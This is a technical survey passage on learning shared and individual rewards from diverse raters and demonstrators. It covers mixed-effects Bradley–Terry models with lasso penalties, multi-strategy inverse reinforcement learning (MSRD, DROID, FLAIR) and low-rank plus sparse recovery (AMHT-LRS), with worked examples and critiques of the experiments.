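A simpler approach gives each rater a reliability score. One such model, Crowd-BT (2013), is effectively a mixture of the common reward and its negative, according to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026). This approach would treat the observant rater from the recipe example, who agrees with everyone except about forbidden ingredients, as slightly unreliable on every subject. Xu and colleagues object to such models, arguing that people who disagree are not necessarily adversarial.

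### Group lasso or lasso

The choices alone do not determine the split between η and b_u, because adding a vector to η and subtracting it from every b_u leaves all predictions unchanged. The penalty on the deviations settles the matter, as *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) explains for a similar model, the data shared lasso. That model also penalizes the common part, which disappears if its penalty is too high relative to the penalty on deviations. Xu and colleagues leave η unpenalized and use one of two penalties on the deviations:

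- **Group lasso:** the sum of the deviations' lengths, ‖b_u‖₂, as in Outlier Pursuit. Most raters then have no deviation at all, and the rest may deviate on everything.
- **Lasso:** the sum over raters of ‖b_u‖₁, the absolute values of the entries. Any rater may deviate, but typically on few features.

The 2018 paper proposes using the group lasso when each item is its own feature, as in a ranking of colleges, and the lasso when the features are visual properties of images.

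Suppose the evidence for a deviation on the five features of the earlier example is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 2), and the threshold is 1. The lasso moves each entry toward zero by 1, stopping at zero, which gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The group lasso shortens the whole vector by 1, giving about (0.15, −0.10, 0.05, −0.15, 1.03). It keeps the entry for observance, but also four entries that are probably noise. If the evidence is instead 0.6 on every feature, the lasso sets every entry to zero, while the group lasso keeps about a quarter of each because the vector's length, 1.34, is above the threshold.

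Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, derived error bounds for both penalties in linear regression. Suppose there are N raters, and each deviating rater has k unusual features out of d. Ignoring constants, the bound on squared error per deviating rater grows with d + ln N for the group lasso and with k ln(Nd) for the lasso. With 1,000 raters and 10 features, the group lasso has the smaller bound once k reaches 2. With 4,096 features, k must reach about 270. The group lasso therefore suits short lists of attributes, or raters who differ on nearly everything, while the lasso suits raters who deviate on only a few of many features. If only a few raters deviate, and each on only a few features, the two penalties can be added, as Friedman (2010) does in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*.

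Both penalties pull η toward the majority. If the reward vectors were known exactly, the lasso would set each entry of η to the raters' median. A value that 40% of raters hold and the other 60% are indifferent to would then have a common weight of zero, and in a pool of 1,000 raters the model would store it as 400 separate corrections.

### From consensus to overfitting

Xu and colleagues do not fix the strength of the penalty in advance. Their algorithm, the Linearized Bregman Iteration, produces a whole sequence of models. In the 2016 version it starts from the HodgeRank solution, with every b_u and γ_u at zero, and then repeats these steps:

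1. Predict every choice with the current values and compute the errors. In the Bradley–Terry version, an error is the actual choice (1 for left, 0 for right) minus the predicted probability.
2. Adjust η to reduce the errors.
3. For each rater, multiply each error by that pair's Δ, sum the results, and add a small multiple of the sum to a running total, z_u. Keep a similar total of the plain errors for γ_u.
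4. If z_u is no longer than 1, leave b_u at zero. Otherwise, shorten z_u by 1 and multiply it by a constant κ to get b_u. Treat γ_u in the same way.

Step 4 is the group-lasso version. The lasso version applies the threshold to each entry separately. The 2018 version also starts η at zero, but η has no threshold and becomes nonzero first.

In the recipe example, the consensus predicts a 62% chance that the observant rater will choose the recipe with the forbidden ingredient, but the true chance is 18%. Each such pair therefore adds 0.44 on average to the sum for observance. These contributions build up in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel. Large deviations cross the threshold before smaller ones. If the algorithm runs long enough, every rater gets a separate reward vector, which is usually overfitted.

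The algorithm has an advantage over the ordinary lasso, which shrinks even the values it keeps. Osher, Ruan and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions*, illustrate this with a single observation y. The running time t corresponds to one over the lasso penalty. Both methods give zero until t = 1/y. After that, the lasso gives y − 1/t, while the idealized form of the Bregman method, with very small steps and very large κ, gives y itself. For y = 2 and t = 1, the lasso gives 1 and the idealized Bregman method gives 2. The method can thus keep a strong personal value at full size while still excluding weak ones.

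They also prove that, for linear regression with a lasso penalty, the path selects all the true nonzero entries before any false ones, with high probability. This requires the true entries to be large enough compared with the noise, and the irrelevant variables not to resemble combinations of the relevant ones too closely. Checking the second condition directly requires knowing which entries are truly nonzero. The theorem doesn't cover the Bradley–Terry version or the group penalty.

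The researchers choose when to stop the algorithm by cross-validation. They divide the training comparisons into several parts, run the algorithm on all but one, and measure the prediction error on the remaining part at a list of times. They repeat this for each part and choose the time with the lowest average error. The stopping time is the same for every rater, and raters who supplied more comparisons have more influence on it.

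This disadvantages raters who give few comparisons. The sum in step 3 grows with the number of comparisons, so a rater with 200 comparisons crosses the threshold about ten times sooner than a rater with 20 and the same values. If one pair in ten is like the recipe example, the observant rater's 20 comparisons produce an expected sum of only 0.88 for observance. For a rater with 200 comparisons and no unusual values, random errors can produce a sum of around 7 on some feature, assuming typical feature differences of size 1. The algorithm may therefore admit this rater's noise before it admits the observant rater's real value.

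*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) uses the same kind of group penalty but scales it to the amount of data. In effect, the threshold for a rater's summed errors grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, as random error does, so it is about a third as high for a rater with 20 comparisons as for one with 200. The observant rater's value would still be hard to distinguish from noise, but it wouldn't get an extra penalty just because other raters made more comparisons.

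Xu's group later acknowledged another weakness: the group lasso ignores weak personal signals. *iSplit LBI* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore fits a dense deviation for every rater, with a squared penalty that keeps it close to a sparse one. It uses the sparse deviation to flag abnormal raters and the dense one to make predictions. On college comparisons where raters could also answer "I cannot decide", the method scored 0.65 on F1, a measure of accuracy, against 0.55 for the best competitor. Most of the improvement came from predicting those undecided answers, and the competitors fitted only one common ranking, so this result doesn't establish that weak personal signals help.

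### Experiments

The 2018 paper compares three versions of the model with seven methods that fit a single ranking for everyone. The table gives the share of test comparisons that each method predicted wrongly, averaged over repeated random splits.

| Data | Raters | HodgeRank | Best single-ranking method | Mixed effects, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.180 |
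| MovieLens films | 420 | 0.436 | 0.422 | 0.328 |
| Image quality | part of a pool of 342 | 0.187 | 0.149 | 0.071 |
| World colleges | 340 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.256 |

Personalization helped in every case. But none of the seven competitors was a low-rank model or a separate model for each rater, so the results do not show that sparse deviations are the best way to personalize.

Xu and colleagues simulated 20 items with 10 random features, and each user made between 50 and 200 comparisons. Every entry of a user's deviation had a 40% chance of being nonzero and followed the same distribution as the entries of the common vector. The data therefore contain many deviations of exactly the kind the model looks for. The chance that a user has no deviation is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so the simulation doesn't test whether most people follow the consensus. Each user also made at least five times as many comparisons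 as there were features, so overfitting is much less of a danger than in a typical preference dataset for language models.

The 2016 simulation is closer to the model's premise. It has 500 raters and 30 items, and 60% of the raters have no personal ranking. The simulation's settings imply that noise contributes 0.09 to the mean squared error, and the planted rankings and position biases another 0.04. HodgeRank's error was 0.130, so it missed all the individual variation, while the mixed-effects model's error was 0.095, so it recovered almost nine-tenths of that variation. However, each rater made 100 to 500 comparisons.

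For MovieLens, the researchers selected 100 films and users with at least 20 ratings each, described the films by 18 genres, and turned each user's ratings into comparisons. Twenty ratings can yield up to 190 comparisons, but these reflect only 20 judgements. Every test pair included at least one film that was absent from the training data, so the model had to predict from genres. The error rates in the table come from individual users, but the deviations described later in the paper belong to 21 occupation groups, so they don't show how people within the same occupation differ. Farmers, artists and tradespeople departed from the common ranking first, and homemakers, writers and the self-employed last.

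Position bias may explain much of the image-quality result, the most impressive in the table. The model is scored on how well it predicts clicks, so predicting that a rater will click left again lowers its error. The ten most biased raters made 629 comparisons for the reference image used in this result. The full dataset has 52,043 comparisons for 15 reference images, so if this image received an average share, those raters supplied about 18% of its data. A single ranking would get about half of their clicks wrong, which would add about 9 percentage points to its error. The total gap between HodgeRank and the mixed-effects model is 12 points.

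The college data most closely resemble the situation of many real raters. The 340 participants made 8,823 comparisons among 261 colleges, an average of 26 each. In the 2016 analysis, only seven people received a personal ranking at the chosen stopping time. Xu and colleagues explain that others also appeared to deviate strongly but had made too few comparisons. The method gave these people the consensus ranking, whatever their actual preferences, to avoid fitting noise.

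The true ages are known in the face-age data, which have 94 raters and 14,011 comparisons. The common ranking placed a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old, while one of the deviating raters ordered the two correctly. Another deviating rater almost reversed the common ranking, and Xu and colleagues recommend removing such people before computing a consensus. Both raters have large deviations, so a developer could not tell from the size of b_u alone which of them to listen to.

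### One consensus or several

Xu and colleagues argue that low-rank collaborative filtering, the approach behind many recommender systems, is a poor fit for crowds in which most people agree and a few differ strongly. The argument is good when the few have unrelated tastes, because twenty such people can require twenty extra shared directions, each serving one person. A low-rank model with fewer directions would fail to capture some of their tastes, while the mixed-effects model can fit a separate deviation for each person who supplies enough comparisons.

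The argument fails when there are several common kinds of rater. Suppose that 510 people out of 1,000 share one reward vector and 490 share a very different one. In the simplest version of Duan and Wang's method, which estimates a single number for each rater, the common value settles near the larger group's value. With enough data, the method gives a personal correction to everyone in the smaller group and to no one in the larger. A mixed-effects model would similarly treat almost half the population as deviating annotators. With 18 features, it would have to estimate 490 × 18 = 8,820 numbers for them, with each person's 18 estimated from that person's comparisons alone. A second shared direction would need 18 numbers plus a weight for each rater, and everyone's comparisons would help to estimate that direction.

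A model can have several shared patterns and still allow exceptions. Okazaki and Kawano (2024), in *Multi-task learning via robust regularized clustering with non-convex group penalties*, sort related prediction problems into clusters while detecting outliers that fit none of them. Duan and Wang's framework also allows clusters, or a low-rank set of centers. In the low-rank case, it penalizes the distance ‖θ_u − V w_u‖₂, which is equivalent to fitting the full model θ_u = V w_u + b_u with a group lasso on b_u. The shared subspace can then represent the main values of both camps. But the group penalty still keeps or drops each rater's deviation as a whole, so if a rater has one unusual value, the model must either miss it or fit noise on all the other features.

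## Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation: a shared task reward plus a reward for each strategy

People also reveal what they value by performing a task themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward from such demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. In the common maximum-entropy version, the probability of a sequence is proportional to e raised to its total reward. If only two sequences are possible, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so a demonstration is like choosing one sequence over all the others the rater could have produced.

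Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, brought the idea of a common reward with deviations to IRL. Their method, Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), is for raters who pursue the same task in different styles, as tennis players all try to win but some rush to the net and others counterattack. The reward for strategy i is

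R_i = R_0 + α_i R̃_i.

R_0 is the task reward shared by all strategies, R̃_i is the reward specific to strategy i, and α_i is a positive number that the researchers choose in advance. If the rewards were linear in a list of features, this would be the mixed-effects model θ_u = η + b_u, with η for the task and b_u for the strategy. Here both parts are neural networks, so a strategy can depart from the task reward in complicated ways, and the residual has no list of features on which it could be sparse. Each residual belongs to a strategy, which may be used by one person or many.

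### Training two networks against a policy

MSRD builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2018 method that trains a reward and a policy against each other. A policy π_i(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The formula

D(s,a) = exp(R_i(s,a)) / (exp(R_i(s,a)) + π_i(a|s))

estimates the probability that an action came from a person and not from the policy. MSRD repeats four steps for each strategy:

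1. Run π_i and record what it does.
2. Draw some human demonstrations of strategy i.
3. Adjust R_0 and R̃_i to raise D on the demonstrations and lower it on the policy's actions.
4. Update π_i by reinforcement learning so that it earns more of the reward R_i.

Once the policy behaves just like the demonstrators, nothing distinguishes the two sources and D is 0.5 everywhere.

Chen and colleagues first considered giving each R_i its own complete network and penalizing its distance from R_0. In that design, R_0 learns only by copying the other networks, and the penalty slows their learning until R_0 has learned something useful. They therefore compute R_i as the sum of two networks, R_0 and R̃_i. Step 3 trains R_0 directly on every strategy's demonstrations, so R̃_i learns only the difference.

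Step 3 also includes a penalty, α_i times the average of |R̃_i(s,a)|. Since α_i|R̃_i| equals |R_i − R_0|, doubling α_i and halving R̃_i changes neither the reward nor the penalty. The choice of α_i therefore doesn't affect which rewards fit best, though it may affect how fast training goes. Chen and colleagues instead interpret a larger α_i as giving the style more influence but also penalizing it more.

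### Why the split needs a penalty

As in the mixed-effects model, only the penalty determines how much of the total reward goes to the shared part. Suppose three strategies give an action total rewards of 5, 5 and 1. The task reward could be 5, with residuals of 0, 0 and −4, or 100, with residuals of −95, −95 and −99. If the three strategies take the action equally often, the penalties are proportional to 4 and 289, and the penalty is again lowest when the shared value is the median, 5.

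The penalty thus moves whatever most strategies have in common into R_0, whether or not it is part of the task. In table tennis, for example, a slice and a topspin stroke both put spin on the ball, while a push does not. With these three strategies, the penalty favors treating a reward for spin as part of the task and the push as an exception. How many people use each stroke doesn't matter, because the training loop trains on each strategy equally often.

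*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by taking the reward specific to each task as given and learning only a "common-sense" reward that all tasks share. This isn't possible for raters, because neither their shared values nor their personal ones are known in advance.

### Experiments with MSRD

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum on a cart and making a one-legged robot move forward. The table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones.

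| True reward | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum task (20 strategies) | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Hopper task (2 strategies) | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Pendulum styles, average | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Hopper, hopping style | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Hopper, crawling style | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The pendulum task gives the clearest result. AIRL fitted one reward to all 20 strategies and confused the goal with some of the styles, while MSRD recovered the goal almost perfectly. The evidence on styles is weaker. For those rows, the researchers trained AIRL separately on each strategy, so its reward includes the task as well as the style, which puts it at a disadvantage when the target is the style alone. The difference between 0.779 and 0.635 has a p-value of 0.043 in a one-tailed test (about 0.086 in a two-tailed test). The demonstrators were also simulated agents, trained on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently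 from each other, and the two were added linearly, as the model assumes.

In the physical experiment, 10 graduate students guided a robot arm through push, slice and topspin strokes, both forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training per strategy, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and it returned 90% with topspin, its best stroke. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 on nine successful demonstrations and 1.284 after the researchers altered the recordings so that the returns failed. The researchers assigned the strokes, and the model had one residual per stroke, so the study doesn't test whether a residual can capture an individual's preferences.

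*DROID* (Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each person a residual. The raters were 37 planners who had designed driving routes for NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars, with only two to five days of routes each. DROID learns from recordings alone, without running a policy in a simulator. It splits the reward as MSRD does, and also splits the estimated future reward of each action into a shared and a personal part, with a penalty on the personal part. The researchers held out one day per planner and measured the average log-likelihood of the planners' choices, where higher is better.

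| Model | Training days | Held-out days |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | −9.1 | −22.6 |
| A separate model for each planner | −15.7 | −17.4 |
| MSRD, adapted to recordings | −27.7 | −149.0 |
| DROID | −7.3 | −18.5 |

Penalizing the personal reward was not enough to make MSRD generalize. DROID generalized far better, but on held-out days it predicted the planners' choices slightly less well than separate models did. It did better on the shared goal, with routes that ended 0.28 units from the destination on those days, compared with 5.95 for the separate models. The planners may also have differed little. Only seven of the 666 pairs of planners differed significantly, and most of those seven included the same person, though a few days of routes per planner would reveal only large differences. The penalty had the same relative strength for every planner, although those with fewer routes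 needed more shrinkage.

### When a rater rejects the task

MSRD assumes that everyone puts the task first and that the residual is a matter of style. A parent who misses most balls on purpose so that a child can win doesn't fit this assumption. If the shared reward for returning the ball is 2 higher than the reward for missing, an ordinary player returns 88% of balls. The parent returns 12%, which corresponds to a gap of −2, so the parent's residual must change the gap by −4. A player who differs only in spin needs no residual on this choice.

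The parent's large residual incurs the largest penalty, but how much the penalty shrinks it depends on the penalty's form. The table shows maximum-likelihood fits to this single choice, with the shared reward fixed, unlimited data and a penalty weight of 0.1.

| Player | Actual returns | Fitted, absolute penalty | Fitted, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Slightly less keen | 80% | 88% | 85% |
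| Parent | 12% | 22% | 51% |

The absolute penalty moves the fitted probability toward the shared one by at most the penalty weight. The model keeps most of the parent's unusual goal but completely erases the slight preference. The squared penalty preserves part of the slight preference but makes the parent seem almost indifferent to returning the ball. The formula in the MSRD paper uses the absolute penalty, although Chen and colleagues call it L2 regularization, which usually means the squared one. In later experiments, the same group used a weight of 0.01, at which an absolute penalty would give the parent a fitted probability of 13%.

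How researchers collect and label demonstrations can matter more than the penalty. In the table-tennis study, they kept only recordings in which the ball landed on the opponent's side and the stroke resembled the assigned one. This filter would have removed the parent's deliberate misses. If the researchers had kept those misses and labeled them "push", the model would have pooled them with everyone else's pushes and treated them mostly as noise. MSRD can represent the parent's goal only if someone first recognizes that the parent needs a separate label.

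Even with a separate label, the data may not show whether the parent is unwilling or unable to return the ball. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) attributes differences between demonstrators to expertise and tries to recover the optimal policy, so it would treat the parent as a poor player. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires researchers to state how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible behavior, then keeps every reward consistent with all these limits. If the limit for the parent is too strict, the method rules out the true task reward, but with a limit loose enough to avoid this, the parent's demonstrations rule out very little. Either way, the method estimates only the shared task reward and does not model the parent's own goal.

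### FLAIR: deciding when someone needs a new strategy

Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, removed the need for labels. Their method, FLAIR, takes demonstrations one at a time and handles each new one as follows:

1. Try many random mixtures of the policies learned so far. A mixture takes a weighted average of their actions, with non-negative weights that sum to one.
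2. Measure how much the states that each mixture visits differ from those in the demonstration, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
3. If the best mixture's divergence is below a threshold ε, store its weights and stop.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy and strategy reward on this demonstration with AIRL. Keep them if the new policy matches the demonstration better than the best mixture does.

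This is a rule for deciding when someone lies outside the known set. A rater whom the existing strategies can explain gets only weights, like w_u in the low-rank model. A rater whom they can't explain gets something closer to a new column of V than to a private residual b_u, because later raters can use the new strategy too. (The correspondence is loose, since FLAIR mixes actions and not rewards.)

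The rule can easily treat noise as a new strategy. Step 4 evaluates the new policy on the same demonstration that trained it, while the mixture can adjust only a few weights. A clumsy demonstration may therefore produce its own strategy. One test used 100 demonstrations built from five basic policies and 95 random mixtures of them. Five strategies would have been enough for each task, but FLAIR created 17 for the pendulum, 10 for a simulated lunar lander and 6 for a two-legged walker. The order of the demonstrations may explain some of the surplus, because a mixture looks new if it arrives before the policies it combines.

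The threshold also needs tuning for each task. Chen and colleagues set ε to 1 for the pendulum, 40 for the lander and 8 for the walker. For the pendulum, they report an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they counted a demonstration as truly new if the policy from step 4 beat the best mixture, so the score measures how well the threshold predicts the outcome of step 4, not how well it identifies people with different values.

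With ten demonstrations per task, FLAIR's returns were 57% higher on average than those of the best competing method, and finding a mixture took 78% fewer trial runs than training a new policy. The results for MSRD were much less favorable in these experiments than in the 2020 paper. Even with the correct labels, MSRD did worse than separate AIRL models on seven of nine measures of how well the policies performed the task and matched individual styles. Its task reward was still better than that of a single AIRL model fitted to everyone, with correlations of 0.586 against 0.502 for the lander and 0.401 against 0.281 for the walker.

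FLAIR adds a training term that makes each strategy's reward score a demonstration according to that strategy's weight in the mixture. Without this term, the strategy rewards on the pendulum barely distinguished one strategy from another, but the task reward was just as accurate (a correlation of 0.954 without the term and 0.953 with it). MSRD's penalty was therefore enough to recover the shared part but not to make the residuals informative.

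A study with 28 people tested FLAIR on a table-tennis robot. One person first demonstrated four strokes, from which the researchers made 20 mixtures. Each participant then demonstrated a preferred stroke and later rated the robot's versions of it. The closest mixture scored 96.6 out of 120 for matching the participant's style, against 90.0 for a policy trained from scratch with only 20 practice runs. Their task performance scores were 66.9 and 56.6 out of 80. But the participants had practiced the same four strokes before choosing a favorite, so their preferences probably lay within the known set. The researchers also never used the rule for adding a strategy.

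FLAIR would probably give the parent a new strategy, since a mixture of four good strokes is unlikely to miss as often as the parent, who misses on purpose. It would then also use the parent's demonstration to update the shared task reward. Chen and colleagues warn that unrepresentative early demonstrations can bias that reward, so the parent's effect on it would depend on how early the demonstration came.

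### Shared constraints and shared bases

Two methods from 2026 also learn from raters with different goals, but neither gives each rater a residual. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) sorts unlabeled demonstrations into groups, each with its own weights on known features, and infers hard constraints that apply to everyone. Only states that nobody visited can become constraints. Unlike in MSRD, where the majority of strategies determines the shared reward, one person can therefore block a shared constraint by visiting the state it would forbid. This protects unusual raters but also lets one careless person remove a real safety limit. Missing data can also produce false constraints. In a test with 20 demonstrations on a six-by-six grid, the method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also some ordinary squares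 that no one had crossed.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) returns to a low-rank model, in which each rater's behavior is a mixture of K shared patterns with weights that can be negative. It computes a reward for each pattern instead of for each rater, which was up to 13 times faster with 128 raters than fitting each rater separately. A rater can skip a state if the raters who visit it differ enough to reveal all K patterns there. The parent could have a negative weight on a pattern for returning the ball and would need no residual. But like any low-rank model, it loses values that lie outside the shared patterns.

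## AMHT-LRS: a shared subspace plus a sparse vector for each user

Pal and colleagues study the full model θ_u = V w_u + b_u, with any number of shared directions and at most k nonzero entries in each b_u. A rater can then belong to one of several common types and still have one unusual value. They apply the model to recommendation, where a company may have millions of users but only a few ratings from most of them.

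Their theory uses numerical responses, such as film ratings, instead of comparisons. Rater u gives m responses of the form

y = xᵀθ_u + noise,

where x lists the d features of an item and the noise has variance σ². Their algorithm is AMHT-LRS, short for alternating minimization with hard thresholding for a low-rank and sparse model.

### One round of the algorithm

Fitting everything at once is hard because V and w_u multiply each other and there are many ways to choose k features out of d. AMHT-LRS therefore fits one part at a time and holds the others fixed. Let X_u be the m × d matrix of item features that rater u saw, and y_u the list of that rater's responses. Each round has four steps:

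1. For each rater, compute c = b_u − X_uᵀ(X_u(V w_u + b_u) − y_u)/m, which is a gradient step on the residual. Set every entry of c whose absolute value is at most a threshold Δ to zero, keep the others at full size, and use the result as the new b_u. Repeat this several times.
2. Subtract X_u b_u from the rater's responses and fit w_u to the remainder by least squares.
3. Fit V by least squares to all raters' responses, with every w_u and b_u fixed.
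4. Replace the columns of V with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace.

Suppose four raters judge responses on the same five features again: accuracy, brevity, warmth, formality and religious observance. One rater has the reward vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 2) and the other three have (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The right answer is one shared direction, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0)/2, a weight of 2 for everyone, and a residual of 2 on observance for the first rater. To keep the arithmetic short, assume no noise and that X_uᵀX_u/m is the identity matrix, so c is θ_u − V w_u.

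A natural starting direction is the average reward vector, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5), scaled to length one, which wrongly includes some observance. Projecting the raters' reward vectors onto this direction gives a weight of 2.43 for the observant rater and 1.94 for the others. In step 1, c is (−0.18, −0.18, −0.18, −0.18, 1.41) for the observant rater and (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, −0.47) for the rest. With a threshold of 1, only the 1.41 is kept. Step 2 lowers the observant rater's weight to 2.08. In step 3, the shared direction becomes proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.16), because the residual now accounts for most of the observance. After a second round, the residual is 1.84 and the observance entry in the shared direction is 0.04.

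The threshold has to start high and fall. At first, errors in V affect every entry of c, so only large personal values stand out. As V improves, smaller values become visible. Unlike the lasso, hard thresholding doesn't shrink the values it keeps.

The simplest case, with one shared direction, equal weights and no noise, is the mixed-effects model η + b_u with sparse deviations. For this case, Pal and colleagues prove that the algorithm can start with everything at zero. They also show that, with high probability, it never gives a rater a deviation on a feature where that rater has none.

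### The assumptions

The general theorem needs more. Let λ_1 ≥ … ≥ λ_K be the eigenvalues of (K/N) Σ_u w_u w_uᵀ, which measure how much the raters as a group use each shared direction. Let ζ be the largest number of raters who have a nonzero residual on the same feature, and let c stand for constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Its main assumptions are:

- The shared directions and weights are incoherent, with μ measuring concentration as in robust PCA. For the weights, this means that each w_u has squared length at most μλ_K.
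- The raters are diverse, so λ_K is not much smaller than λ_1. If nobody's weights use one of the directions, λ_K is zero and the guarantee is empty.
- Few raters share a personal feature: ζ ≤ cN√(λ_K/λ_1)/(K²μ).
- The starting point V₀ is close to the true subspace: ‖(I − VVᵀ)V₀‖_F ≤ c√(λ_K/λ_1).

Step 1 works because the shared directions are spread over all features. The error in V w_u is then small on each feature, and a real personal value exceeds it. If a shared direction consisted of one feature, an error in its weight would look exactly like a personal value.

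Pal and colleagues suggest finding a starting point by averaging y²xxᵀ over all responses and taking the leading eigenvectors. Responses tend to be far from zero when an item's features point in a direction that raters care about. The expected value of this average is a multiple of the identity matrix plus (2/N) Σ_u θ_u θ_uᵀ, so the leading eigenvectors lie close to the shared subspace if the residuals are small and scattered. They work out the details for K = 1. In practice they usually start from a random V, which the theorem doesn't cover.

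### Why the theorem excludes a minority bloc

The limit on ζ is needed because a per-rater limit on residuals doesn't determine the split between shared and individual values. Take one shared direction with equal weights, and suppose some raters have a residual of 2 on observance and the rest have none. As in the mixed-effects model, we can add 2 to the shared vector's observance entry and subtract 2 from everyone's residual without changing any prediction. The observant raters now have no residual, and everyone else has a residual of −2. Each rater has at most one nonzero residual entry in both versions, so a limit of k = 1 permits both. To rule out the second version, we need to limit how many raters can have a nonzero residual on the same feature, and this works only if fewer than half of the raters are observant.

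The theorem's actual limit is far stricter when K is large. With K = 8, μ = 1, equal eigenvalues and c = 1, at most one rater in 64 may have an unusual value on a given feature, which allows 15 people in a pool of 1,000. A religious minority that makes up 10% of the pool is well above this limit.

The bloc could instead have a shared direction of its own, but the theorem's bounds are poor in that case too. If the bloc's value is a single feature, μ must be at least d/K, which is 25 for d = 50 and K = 2. The required total number of responses includes a term that grows with μ⁵, which is about 10 million here. Spreading the bloc's direction over all features removes this problem, but the raters still lack diversity. Suppose 90% of raters put a weight of 1 on one direction and 10% put a weight of 1 on another. Then λ_1/λ_K is 9 and μ is at least 5. The theorem requires each rater to supply a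 number of responses proportional to K²μ(λ_1/λ_K)², which is at least 1,620, compared with 4 if the two groups were equal in size.

These are sufficient conditions, and the algorithm may do better in practice. The four-rater example suggests how it can fail. If two raters are observant, the starting direction is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The entries of c for observance are 0.8 for the observant raters and −0.8 for the other two, so none passes a threshold of 1. Step 3 then raises the observance entry in the shared direction to 1.2 times the others. After refitting the weights, the model gives the non-observant raters an observance weight of 0.88 instead of 0, and the observant raters 1.41 instead of 2.

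A lower threshold would let the model correct this by giving the non-observant raters a personal aversion to observance. The predictions could then be right for everyone if there were plenty of data, but with few responses, those raters would have to provide evidence against a value they never expressed.

### How many responses the theorem needs

Ignoring constants, logarithms, μ and the eigenvalues, the theorem requires about k + K³ responses from each rater and kdK⁴ in total. Pal and colleagues estimate that any method would need at least about k + K per rater and dK in total. The per-rater requirement is therefore close to optimal in k but not in K, and the total is about kK³ times the estimated minimum.

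| | d = 50, K = 1, k = 5 | d = 4,096, K = 8, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per rater | 6 | 517 |
| Responses in total | 250 | 84 million |
| Raters needed if each gives that many | 42 | 162,000 |

The second column uses the same number of features as LoRe, whose PRISM data fall far short of these figures. The K³ also limits how many shared directions are worth having. With d = 50 and K = 4, the theorem requires about 69 responses per rater, which is enough to fit a separate 50-number model for each rater.

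Once V is known, a new rater with m responses has an expected squared prediction error, beyond the noise itself, of about

σ²(k + K)/m, compared with σ²d/m for a separate model.

With d = 50, K = 1, k = 5 and m = 22, the sparse model's error is 0.27σ² and the separate model's is 2.27σ². To account for the search for the right five features, we usually replace k with k log(d/k). This raises the sparse model's error to 0.57σ², which is still a quarter of the separate model's.

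The formula also leaves out the error in V. The full bound adds a term of σ²μ²K³d/(mN), which shrinks as more raters join and is only 0.01σ² in this example, with 241 raters and μ = 1. A second term, σ²K³/(mλ_K), doesn't depend on N. For K = 8, m = 22 and λ_K = 1, it is 23σ², compared with 0.59σ² from the short formula, so the short formula is a good summary only when K is very small. The second term may come from the method of proof, because errors in a shared direction should partly average out over raters.

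More raters can't always make up for having very little data from each. For low-rank models with one response per rater, *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression (2025)* gives a case in which, with probability 7/8, some of the best-fitting models have a shared subspace orthogonal to the true one.

### Experiments on ratings

Pal and colleagues tested linear models with 50 features on three sets of ratings. They compared AMHT-LRS with one reward vector for everyone, a separate vector for each rater, a low-rank model without residuals, and prompt learning, which appends a learned list of numbers to the item's features. In a linear model, prompt learning only adds a constant to each rater's predictions, so it is a weak baseline. The table shows how many numbers each of the main models stores.

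| Data | Raters | K | k | Low-rank | AMHT-LRS | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 241 groups | 1 | 5 | 291 | 1,496 | 12,050 |
| Jester | 100 people | 1 | 1 | 150 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Netflix | 1,000 people | 1 | 1 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 50,000 |

AMHT-LRS had a lower root-mean-square error than separate vectors on all three datasets, and also beat the low-rank model. These results are consistent with the theory, but how the researchers built the data limits what we can conclude about individual values.

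For MovieLens, Pal and colleagues sorted about 6,000 people into 241 groups with the same gender, age bracket and occupation. They treated each group as one "user" and predicted its average rating of a film. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to one person before the model is fitted. Each group had between 22 and 3,070 data points, and the ratings of a random 20% of its films went into the validation set. According to the appendix, AMHT-LRS began to outperform separate vectors when it had five personal entries per group. According to the main text, it overtook all the competitors at 15% sparsity, or seven to eight entries.

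The researchers also derived the film features from the same ratings. They fitted a rank-50 matrix to the training ratings and used its 50 numbers for each film as features. This doesn't leak validation data, but any taste too rare for the rank-50 fit to capture is missing from x, so no residual can restore it. The features are also abstract coordinates rather than genres or themes, which makes sparse residuals less plausible.

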